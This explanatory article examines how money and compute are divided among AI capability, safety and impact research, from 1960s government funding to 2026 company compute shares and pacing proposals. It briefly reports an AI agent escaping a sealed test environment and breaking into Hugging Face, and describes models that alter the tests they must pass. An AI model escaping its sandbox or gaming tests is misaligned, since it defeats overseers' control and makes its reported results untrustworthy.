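# Whether society spends too little on AI research, and how research priorities are set

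## What AI research is, and what it means to spend too little on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research involves building computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, and studying how those systems behave and affect the world. Companies, governments, universities and charitable foundations pay for some of it. They divide money, computing power and attention among many kinds of work, and people have complained about the division since at least 1960.

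"AI research" covers several kinds of work, and money for one does not reach the others, so AI can attract plenty of money while some research gets too little. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a partner in an investment firm, compares spending on AI data centres to the building of the railways in the nineteenth century, and sees no bubble in it. In the same interview, which Cheng (程, 2026) published as *专访张宏江* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Zhang said that research on AI safety gets nowhere near enough money. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, heard much the same from AI researchers, who said that companies race to build more capable systems while safety falls behind.

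### The kinds of AI research

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an early example, a checkers program that used the record of its past games to adjust the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

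Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Cheng recounts that in July 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped a sealed test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safety research includes designing test environments that agents can't escape and monitors that detect when they try.

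Impact research is the study of what AI does to people, work, politics and institutions. It does not make models stronger or safer. One example is *The Second Machine Age*, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee about how AI may bring both great wealth and great dislocation.

Public research is research that governments pay for or universities carry out, with results open to all. Because the category is defined by who pays and who may read the results, public research can also belong to any of the other three categories. The Perceptron of 1957, a network of artificial neurons that learned to recognise simple visual patterns, was both public research and capability research. The US Navy paid for it, and its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, published how it worked.

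The line between capability research and safety research is hard to draw. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how an AI company should divide its computing power, Gan (2026) points out that an inspector can far more easily see how many chips a company runs, and even whether they are training a model or serving customers, than whether the research on them is for safety. Any figure for "spending on safety" therefore depends on how someone classifies the research, and a company that wants to look careful has a reason to count more of its research as safety.

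### Under-investment and the next dollar

Society under-invests in something when the next dollar spent on it would bring society more benefit than that dollar would in its best other use. Economists call this a comparison of marginal returns, meaning the return on the next dollar rather than the average return on all the dollars already spent. The size of a budget is a poor guide to whether there is under-investment. The invented figures below describe two fields in a world where $1 million in its best other use brings society $2 million of benefit.

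| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Present budget | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Benefit to society so far | $200 million | $50 billion |
| Benefit per dollar so far | $20 | $5 |
| Benefit of the next $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Under-investment? | No | Yes |

The small field has produced a lot for the money spent on it, and its budget is a thousandth of the large field's. But it has run out of good projects, or of people able to carry them out, so another million would do more good elsewhere. The large field already has $10 billion and should have more. Whether a field has too little money can change even when its budget doesn't. If someone in the small field finds a new method that makes the next million worth $6 million, that field now has too little money.

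Computing power is often scarce inside an AI company, and the same reasoning applies. Gan's model assumes a company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. More for safety means less for customers or for capability research, and Gan works out which cut reduces danger more for each unit of service that customers lose. Slowing capability research delays the day when it is finished and its chips are freed. The answer depends on whether customers could use those chips at once, which can't be inferred from the 5 percent figure. If they could, the delay would deprive them of a lot of service, so the extra computing power for safety should come from their share. If they could not, they would lose little from the delay, and capability research should give up computing power too.

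### Why private and social value differ

The definition is based on what society gains from research, while a company's managers mostly consider what the company gains. Economists have three terms for the ways these gains differ.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. OpenAI decided to run the test in July 2026, but the resulting break-in was at Hugging Face. Research that prevents such break-ins benefits firms that don't help fund it, so a developer that considers only its own finances has a weaker reason to pay for it than society does. The developer still has some reason to pay, because lawsuits and bad publicity cost money.

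A public good is something that many can use at once and from which it is hard to exclude anybody. Suppose a laboratory publishes a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its users. Every rival can run the test the next morning, and running it does not wear it out. Each laboratory then has a motive to wait until another one pays for the work. A company can avoid the problem by keeping a finding secret, and with a method for training stronger models it often will, because the secret earns money. A secret safety finding protects only one company's customers. (Public goods and public research are different things, despite the name: a company's openly published result is a public good, and a government's classified one is not.)

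A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to people who didn't pay for the research. Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, had large spillovers. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes how neural networks were later used in speech recognition, credit approval and the control of robots. Hardly any of the people who profited from these uses had helped fund Rosenblatt's work.

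These ideas alone do not show that society spends too little. Governments and foundations may already have filled the gap that companies leave. Externalities can also be good or bad. Capability research may give people outside the company a cure for a disease or expose them to a new kind of cyberattack, so knowing that it has externalities does not settle whether companies do too much of it or too little.

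### Three yardsticks

Nobody can directly observe the benefit of spending another dollar on AI research, so people who argue about funding usually use one of three proxies, and sometimes switch between them mid-argument.

Social return is the benefit of research to everyone, compared with its cost. It works tolerably well as a measure when the benefits show up in incomes or health. But research can also create dangers, which a return calculated from past income leaves out. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses economic models in which ordinary technology and safety technology compete for the same inventors. In such models, faster growth makes each year more dangerous until safety catches up, but it may also make society rich enough to spend heavily on safety sooner, leaving fewer dangerous years in total. It is therefore uncertain whether accounting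 for these dangers would raise or lower the estimated return. Safety research also scores poorly on this measure because its benefit is harm that doesn't happen.

Expected harm avoided is the size of a possible disaster multiplied by the amount by which research would lower its probability. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1 percent chance of happening, a research programme that cuts the chance by a tenth, to 0.9 percent, saves 1,000 lives on average. US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved, which makes the programme worth $10 billion. If the true chance was only 0.01 percent, the same proportional cut saves ten lives on average and is worth $100 million. A $1 billion programme would therefore cost a tenth of its value in the first case and ten times its value in the second, and there is no record to show which probability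 is right for a disaster that has never happened.

Gan's model has the same sensitivity. One schedule of extra safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on the assumed starting risk. Gan presents these numbers as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports a similar calculation by the economist Charles Jones, who estimates that it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic AI risk. People who use this yardstick at least have to state their assumptions. But they also have to estimate how much the research would lower the risk, and they have even less evidence for that than for the risk itself.

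The third yardstick is comparison with what other fields or other risks receive. Zhang told Cheng about a meeting in Oxford where a Berkeley professor asked the participants what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. Asked the same question, Cheng guessed 95 percent. That figure is only a guess, and even a measured one would be weaker evidence than it seems. Engineers have known for decades how to get electricity from a reactor, so much of the remaining research probably concerns safety. Nuclear power may also spend too much or too little on safety, in which case a field that copied its ratio would repeat the mistake.

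Shares also mislead when total spending is growing fast. If safety spending doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion while capability spending goes from $20 billion to $80 billion, safety's share of the combined total falls from nearly 5 percent to under 2.5 percent, though twice as much safety work is going on. Whether the situation has worsened depends on whether the danger grows with capability spending. It may well do so, but the ratio cannot show it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named for the field's shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, compares safety spending with world GDP and with the AI industry's research budget, and quotes an estimate that 1–3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The paper also calculates expected harm, which is necessary because a small share is alarming only if the danger is large and more research would reduce it.

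### The complaint from 1960 to 2014

The earliest versions were not about budgets. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was attacking a popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and so must always remain under their control. He used the checkers program as a counterexample. Since machines act much faster than people think, he argued, human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", and understanding should therefore "develop pari passu with the performance of the machine" (at the same pace). If people cannot step in once a machine has started, the outcome depends on whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also called it naive to assume that putting new powers to use faster is always better. He wanted scientists to exercise foresight.

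Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, wanted both more capability research and more thought about control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to show them how to stay in charge of it. Good thought it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" (transcribed in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). Barrat observes that later writers usually repeat the prediction but leave out the opening sentence, which expresses Good's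 hope, and the proviso about control, which expresses his worry.

By 1970 Good was arguing that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it, and that "an association for considering it should be started". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger. Good's argument applies the expected-harm yardstick without numbers. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

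The complaint turned explicitly to research in May 2014, in a newspaper article by three physicists and a computer scientist, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014). They compared the response to AI with humanity telling an alien civilisation due to arrive in a few decades that it would leave the lights on. They wrote that "little serious research is devoted to these issues outside non-profit institutes", and named four, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped to found. They also described "an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments", so they were already pointing to a well-funded field that neglected some of its problems. "These issues" included autonomous weapons and economic upheaval as well as loss of control, so the complaint covered both safety and impact research. The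 article gave no figures and did not say what a larger effort could have achieved in 2014, when the systems they worried about did not yet exist. It established that the stakes might be high and the effort small, but to show under-investment they would also have needed to identify useful work that lacked funding.

### Four views today

Current critics fall into roughly four overlapping camps. Some think safety research is far too small for the danger it addresses; *The Economics of p(doom)* calls the underinvestment "colossal". Others think public research is too small, so that questions of wide importance but little commercial value go unanswered, or only companies can answer them. A third camp thinks AI as a whole gets too much money, or gets it for the wrong work. The fourth argues that safety research lacks time more than money. Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in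 *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention is not enough without "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement", meaning deliberately slowing it so that safety work can keep up. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and between countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

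## How governments have decided which AI research to fund

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a military agency, provided most of the money for AI research in the United States from the 1960s through the 1990s. A few officials there could start or end a line of research, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds basic research in universities, gave smaller sums to more people. Almost all of this money went to capability research, since few governments had a budget for AI safety before 2023.

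### Peer review and programme managers

Peer review starts with a researcher's proposal. At NSF, an official called a programme officer sends it to several outside scientists who know the subject. They judge its scientific merit and its likely benefit to society, and often meet as a panel to compare it with competing proposals. The officer considers their advice and the available money, then recommends whether to fund the proposal. A more senior official approves or rejects the recommendation.

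Reviewers who know the subject can catch errors, and they make it harder for an official to reward friends. But they tend to favour work that specialists already consider sound. A proposal that one reviewer thinks brilliant and two think hopeless will usually lose to one that all three think fairly good, even if it had the better chance of changing the field. According to the National Research Council, NSF's method also suited individuals better than large teams in computing. NSF also had to consider how to share its money among the country's regions.

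DARPA relied on the judgment of individual programme managers. It hired scientists, usually academics on a two-year posting, and often put them in charge of funding the field they had worked in. In the 1960s a manager with an idea had to persuade only the office head and the agency's director. The manager chose research groups and gave them contracts that often ran for several years. The office gathered its researchers every year to present and debate their results. Robert Taylor, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1966, could not remember funding a single individual's work. He wanted tenfold improvements and left smaller ones to the armed services and their contractors.

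A manager with this much freedom can back a large, risky project that would divide a panel, but people whom the manager doesn't know or doesn't believe in get nothing. In the 1960s, those people had few other sources of large sums, because the computing office's 1965 budget of $15 million was far larger than those of agencies such as the Office of Naval Research. The office concentrated its money on a few universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and did little to help their graduates continue the same work elsewhere.

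Peer reviewers and programme managers choose among projects. Legislators and agency heads decide how much money a whole field gets, sometimes after asking outsiders for advice. In AI, that advice has mattered more than the decision on any one proposal.

### Licklider's grants and the speech programme

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, became the first head of DARPA's computing office in 1962. The office's military purpose was to improve command and control, but Licklider wanted to make computers into partners for human thought, an idea he had published two years earlier. The agency's director was busy with missile defence and mostly left him alone. Licklider chose projects based on his own research experience and his acquaintance with people in the field.

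In 1963 he began funding Project MAC at MIT, whose main aim was to let many people use one computer at once. About a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget went to AI research, with few specific objectives. DARPA had spent $25 million on the project by 1970, and programmers who had worked on it later wrote the Unix operating system. The National Research Council calls the returns on public spending on AI "clearly enormous", but concedes that the benefits are hard to measure. But a high average return does not show that the field should have received more money.

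Licklider's successors had less freedom. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" military use. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office, could still start a speech recognition programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years and wanted a machine that could understand any speaker and had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His own advisers proposed 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system may have met the goals, but nobody had fully settled in advance how to test it. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase.

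### The ALPAC report on machine translation

By 1963 the Defense Department, NSF and the Central Intelligence Agency had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade, mostly in the hope of reading Russian documents. NSF's director, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist, an AI researcher and two former machine translation researchers who, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with the field's progress.

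ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said a government could fund machine translation research if the work was intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or if it promised an early practical gain. Since the agencies had mostly wanted a practical gain, the committee judged the work by that standard and studied the whole market for translation. It found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. It also found that scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

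Machine translation compared badly with human translation. Based on its own experiment, the committee assumed that people took twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation. When it included readers' time in the cost, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. People could correct the machine output first, but the Air Force office that did this took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65.

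ALPAC reported that the government had spent $20 million in ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because the total included computer equipment and linguistics that had little to do with translation. Some at the Academy feared that the report would also end support for computational linguistics (the use of computers to study language), so they asked Pierce for a separate statement. He recommended $2.5–3 million a year for such work at four or five centres, with no promise of quick applications.

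Substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Lehmann, who had led a project at the University of Texas, writes in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that NSF gave the subject no further attention until 1985. The ALPAC report was not the only cause. Hutchins points out that Georgetown University's project, which the report singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

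Hutchins agrees with the committee that the translations were poor and that the field needed more basic research. But the committee had asked only whether machines would soon save US agencies money on Russian documents. It did not consider what machine translation might be worth to businesses, or to the many people who now use it daily. Its evidence justified cutting projects that promised quick savings, but not dropping the subject for two decades. Even so, steady funding might not have brought good translation much sooner, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in the 1970s.

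### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and the groups at Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, Lighthill (1973) gave what he called a lay person's view in *Artificial Intelligence*. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, examined papers recording that Lighthill charged the council £491.40 for 39 days' work. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill some direction before he began.

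Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He saw progress in automation and in the use of computers to study the brain, as long as each kept to narrow problems. The third part, mostly work on robots, was supposed to join the other two, and he thought it had achieved little. He partly blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a faster computer hardly helps. He doubted that AI was a single field. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, replied that if one took Lighthill's classification seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

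Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, but gives no sum. This was partly because of Lighthill's reputation. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990), who had been a civil servant on a research board, compares its members to a jury, because one firm opinion could settle the matter when nobody was sure. Lam thinks Lighthill's report had most influence on people who had never read it. In the United States, the report prompted the Defense Department to set up its own panel, and DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a clear military purpose, though its support for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell.

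In 1990, Lam judged that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. For example, Lighthill had said that large sums spent on speech recognition were "wholly wasted". Lam thought this still held, because no system for recognising continuous speech had reached the market. Seven years later, Dragon Systems released one with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Its founders, James and Janet Baker, had begun the work as students at Carnegie Mellon, on the programme that Roberts started in 1971 and DARPA later cancelled. Lighthill was criticising past spending, but a funder who took his criticism as advice would have refused to fund the research that led to Dragon's product.

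### The programmes of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort costing roughly $400 million to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Other governments feared falling behind. In Britain a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme, and in 1983 the government and industry agreed to spend about £350 million on it over five years. Opinion among British scientists had also shifted. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had written in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill, but in 1982, Agar notes, he co-wrote a report that recommended a "significant upgrading" of AI at Edinburgh.

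DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. It wanted an automated assistant for pilots, a land vehicle that drove itself and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60 percent of the money was for industry. Figures that the National Research Council reproduces give total federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

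| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 13 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 115 |
| Total | 106 | 274 |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled, although its share of the total fell from 42 to 31 percent. Contractors struggled to meet the programme's targets. Start-ups had built expensive computers specially for LISP, the programming language most AI researchers used, but the market for them collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. The Fifth Generation project's machines also ran, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted them. While that project was still under way, Lam wondered whether Japan and Britain were paying for too much "jam tomorrow".

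All three programmes put a lot of their AI money into machines that reasoned with rules and symbols. Spending more did not help governments identify the approach that would matter most.

### Canada and the neural networks

The most important approach was the neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Public funding for it began in the 1950s, when the Navy paid for the Perceptron. NSF funded basic research on neural networks in the 1970s, which the AAU (2026), an association of research universities, cites when asking Congress for a larger NSF budget. Lighthill thought such models were mainly useful to psychologists. By 1990, Lam reported, companies were selling neural network software and Intel was selling a chip for it, but the uses were still narrow. Most specialists then turned to other methods.

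In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, approved a programme on neural networks proposed by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Neural networks had had some practical successes, such as reading handwritten cheques, but few other funders would have supported the programme. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and paid largely for meetings between researchers who still believed in the approach, among them Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a neural network to win a leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and today's language models are also neural networks.

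In speech recognition, the best products used statistical methods from outside mainstream AI. The National Research Council argued that nobody could have predicted this, so a funder should keep supporting several competing approaches.

People tell the neural network story because it ended well. Many other neglected lines of research led nowhere, and a funder in 2004 could not have known whether neural networks would succeed. Suppose a government gives 100 unpopular ideas $500,000 a year each for ten years, for a total of $500 million. The money would be very well spent if one of them turned out to be as important as neural networks, and mostly wasted if none did. The case for the policy depends on how often neglected ideas succeed, which can't be estimated from one famous success.

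It is also unclear whether more money would have made neural networks succeed much earlier. They needed huge collections of examples, which came with the internet, and fast chips, which the video game industry had paid to develop. Slow computers had also held back the Bakers at IBM in the 1970s, where their speech program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. A grant ten times as large would not have solved that problem. The Canadian money kept a small group at work until computers were fast enough, which is a better argument for long grants than for big ones.

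This history covers only capability research. Someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous could accept it and still regret the grants, because they may have brought dangerous systems closer before anyone knew how to control them.

### What governments spend now

Public spending on AI research is hard to add up. US agencies do not report it in a standard or timely way, and Congress often passes budgets late, according to SCSP (2024), a think tank that favours more spending on AI. The largest sums may be military. For 2026, the president proposed $112.9 billion for Defense Department research and development, 62 percent of the federal total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. If a tenth of the department's share went to AI, that would be more than NSF's whole budget.

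NSF received $8.75 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, after Congress rejected the deep cuts the president had requested. For 2027, the president requested about $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). Congress has not yet agreed on final amounts, and a stopgap law funds the government until December 11, 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

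These totals cover every science that NSF supports, and AI has done better than most. The president's 2026 request would have cut the agency severely but still named AI as one of three priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House made this pledge in July 2026, on the same day that its science adviser told Congress to expect less federal research money overall in 2027. Such a pledge is little guide to how much money goes to AI capability or safety research, because funding a biologist who uses AI to study proteins does not necessarily fund research on AI itself.

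Research on AI's impact may be losing funding. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's budgets for 2024 and 2026 and found that total research funding was about $7.2 billion in both. The budget of a newer directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46 percent. The six older directorates together lost 16 percent, and the one for social sciences, where an economist studying AI's effect on jobs would normally apply, lost 40 percent.

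NSF also runs the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to advanced computing, cloud services and data that their universities might not be able to afford. In August 2026 it announced regional hubs that will share computing power through partnerships with state and local governments. Safety researchers can use these resources as readily as anyone else, so the cost can't be assigned to a single kind of research. One NSF programme was explicitly for safety research, and in 2023 it awarded $10.9 million for work on safe learning systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy, a private foundation.

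The European Commission says it spends about €1 billion a year on AI through the research programme Horizon Europe and a programme that helps businesses and public bodies adopt digital technology. That figure covers both research and adoption, and does not show how much goes to safety. Only estimates are available for China. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that its government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, but that figure is too old and too rough to compare with present American budgets.

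Britain has the clearest public budget for AI safety. The government started what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. It tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and studies how to keep AI systems under human control. In 2025 it also set up the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund began with £15 million and had reached £27 million by early 2026, with part of that coming from companies and foundations.

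## How companies and foundations divide their research money today

The companies that build the most advanced AI models steer research largely by allocating chips, whereas a government agency does it by giving out money. Much the same processors can train a new model, test whether an old one deceives its users, or answer customers' questions, so capability researchers, safety researchers and product teams all draw on one pool of computing power.

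Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview in the autumn of 2025 that dividing the company's computing power was "pain and suffering". He said top executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, decide the split between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips as projects finish.

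AI companies consider revenue, competition and risk when they divide their chips between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers brings in revenue now, and customers may leave if the service is slow. Capability research earns nothing right away, but a company that does too little of it may have a worse product than its rivals next year. The commercial case for safety research is usually weaker. It is strongest when customers won't buy a model that ignores instructions, or when executives fear a lawsuit, a scandal or a catastrophe. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that a company that cuts capability research can use the freed chips to sell more service to customers or do more safety research.

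Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. It also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and service to users. Neither estimate separates safety research from other work.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

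The most direct measurement of that split comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. It covers how much of the company's research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. Safety work took about 6 percent of research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12 percent. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can run a safety experiment.

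The 6 percent is a share of research compute, not of all the company's chips. If research used 60 percent of the chips that week, safety research had 3.6 percent of the total. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because one large training run can temporarily reduce every other project's share.

Computing power also doesn't measure effort. Someone studying the internal workings of a small model may need only a few chips for months of work, while a few dozen engineers training a flagship model need tens of thousands. Safety could therefore have 6 percent of the chips and a much larger share of the researchers. Whether 6 percent is too little depends on whether safety teams have good experiments they can't run for lack of chips.

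Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic gave two reasons for publishing the figure: the allocation of chips shows what a developer is concentrating on, and computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify. As Gan observed, the total is easier to verify than the split between safety and other research. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check its measurements.

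### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led the team.

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power, which would become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023, kept 20 for the team and tripled its total every year, the team's share would fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent after one year and about 2 percent after two.

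By most accounts, the team never got even the promised amount. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, based on interviews with people who knew the team's work, that it had received far less and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned earlier that month, and OpenAI had broken up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

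Several US senators asked about the pledge that summer. OpenAI answered that it had always meant the 20 percent for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. Altman spoke of at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources. This could be a bigger promise than the original if it means a fifth of all the computing OpenAI has. It could also be far easier to keep if the fifth includes training a model to refuse harmful requests or scanning customers' conversations for misuse. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to tell. Outsiders can check such a pledge only if the company states the total, the period and the work that counts.

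Other developers have mostly published less about their budgets. Their safety frameworks and test results describe the dangers they look for but not how much they spend looking. Some also fund research elsewhere. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. The credits are for Tinker, the company's own service for retraining models, so the grants cost it less than cash would and bring it users. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project in early 2026. Such gifts are easier to verify than how a company divides its chips internally, but they are tiny compared with a computing bill of billions of dollars.

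### Counting people and papers

Counting staff avoids the problem that some research needs more chips than other research. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated AI companies' safety staffing and wrote that the people doing this work "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A long-haul airliner carries about 300 passengers. Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the field for several years, counted about 600 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 more people in related work such as policy. He also included charities and universities, so the two estimates are compatible.

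Any count of safety researchers depends on who is included. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people there had concentrated on the safety of future, more general AI, and that departures had left about 16. His numbers leave out the engineers who block harmful requests and the staff who protect the company's computers from thieves. Someone worried about misuse would count both groups, while someone worried about AI escaping human control might count the engineers only in part.

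Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The number of safety papers published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of the field was also growing fast.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* examines 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, most of them recent. A language model estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety. To the analyst's surprise, safety's share of Anthropic's publications fell steadily, and the analyst concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its output around 2023. The analyst also notes that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more, which would lower the share even if the company did as much safety research as ever.

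Titles are weak evidence, and a blog post about a new coding tool is not comparable to a scientific paper. Secrecy probably adds a bias in the opposite direction, making safety look like a larger part of companies' research than it is, because companies tend not to publish their better training methods.

### Where safety work ends and capability work begins

All these measurements require someone to sort research into safety and capability. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (November 2026) tried to write a definition of "capabilities activities" that a law or voluntary agreement could use. They wanted experts to be able to agree on how to apply it. They also wanted restrictions on these activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabelled their work to escape them.

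Westover and Sheffield concede that the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work, would meet all their requirements. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining chips for safety research and for serving outsiders, which spreads both the benefits of AI and knowledge of what the models can do. They don't try to identify every activity that improves capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also largely ignore activities that use little computing power.

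Some research is hard to classify as either safety or capability work. If a model cheats on programming tasks by altering the tests it is supposed to pass, training it to stop makes it both more honest and a better programmer. A company might also build an imitation computer network to find out whether its model can break into one. The test is safety research, but if engineers then train the next model on the same network, they are teaching it to attack. An AI agent that can run safety experiments by itself is perhaps the hardest case, because it can probably run capability experiments too.

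Dean and Larsen (2026) take the same cautious approach in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, counting computing power as capability compute if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Serving customers can partly count, because a company may train its next model on their conversations. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs with the help of AI, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as non-capability work.

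Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes two-thirds of a company's chips or one-fifth. But it might be useless for measuring safety research, because if the error is 6 percent of all computing power, it is as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety research.

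A cautious definition of capability work also gives a low figure for safety. Suppose a company spends 6 percent of its research compute on pure safety work, 84 percent on pure capability work, and 10 percent on work that serves both purposes. Dean and Larsen's rule counts the mixed work as capability, which leaves 6 percent outside the capability total. A company that wanted to look careful could count the mixed work as safety and report 16 percent without making up any experiments. The lower figure is better for someone who wants to slow AI down and fears loopholes, but someone who wants to know how much research is making AI safer would have to count at least part of the mixed work.

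### Why the ratios differ so much

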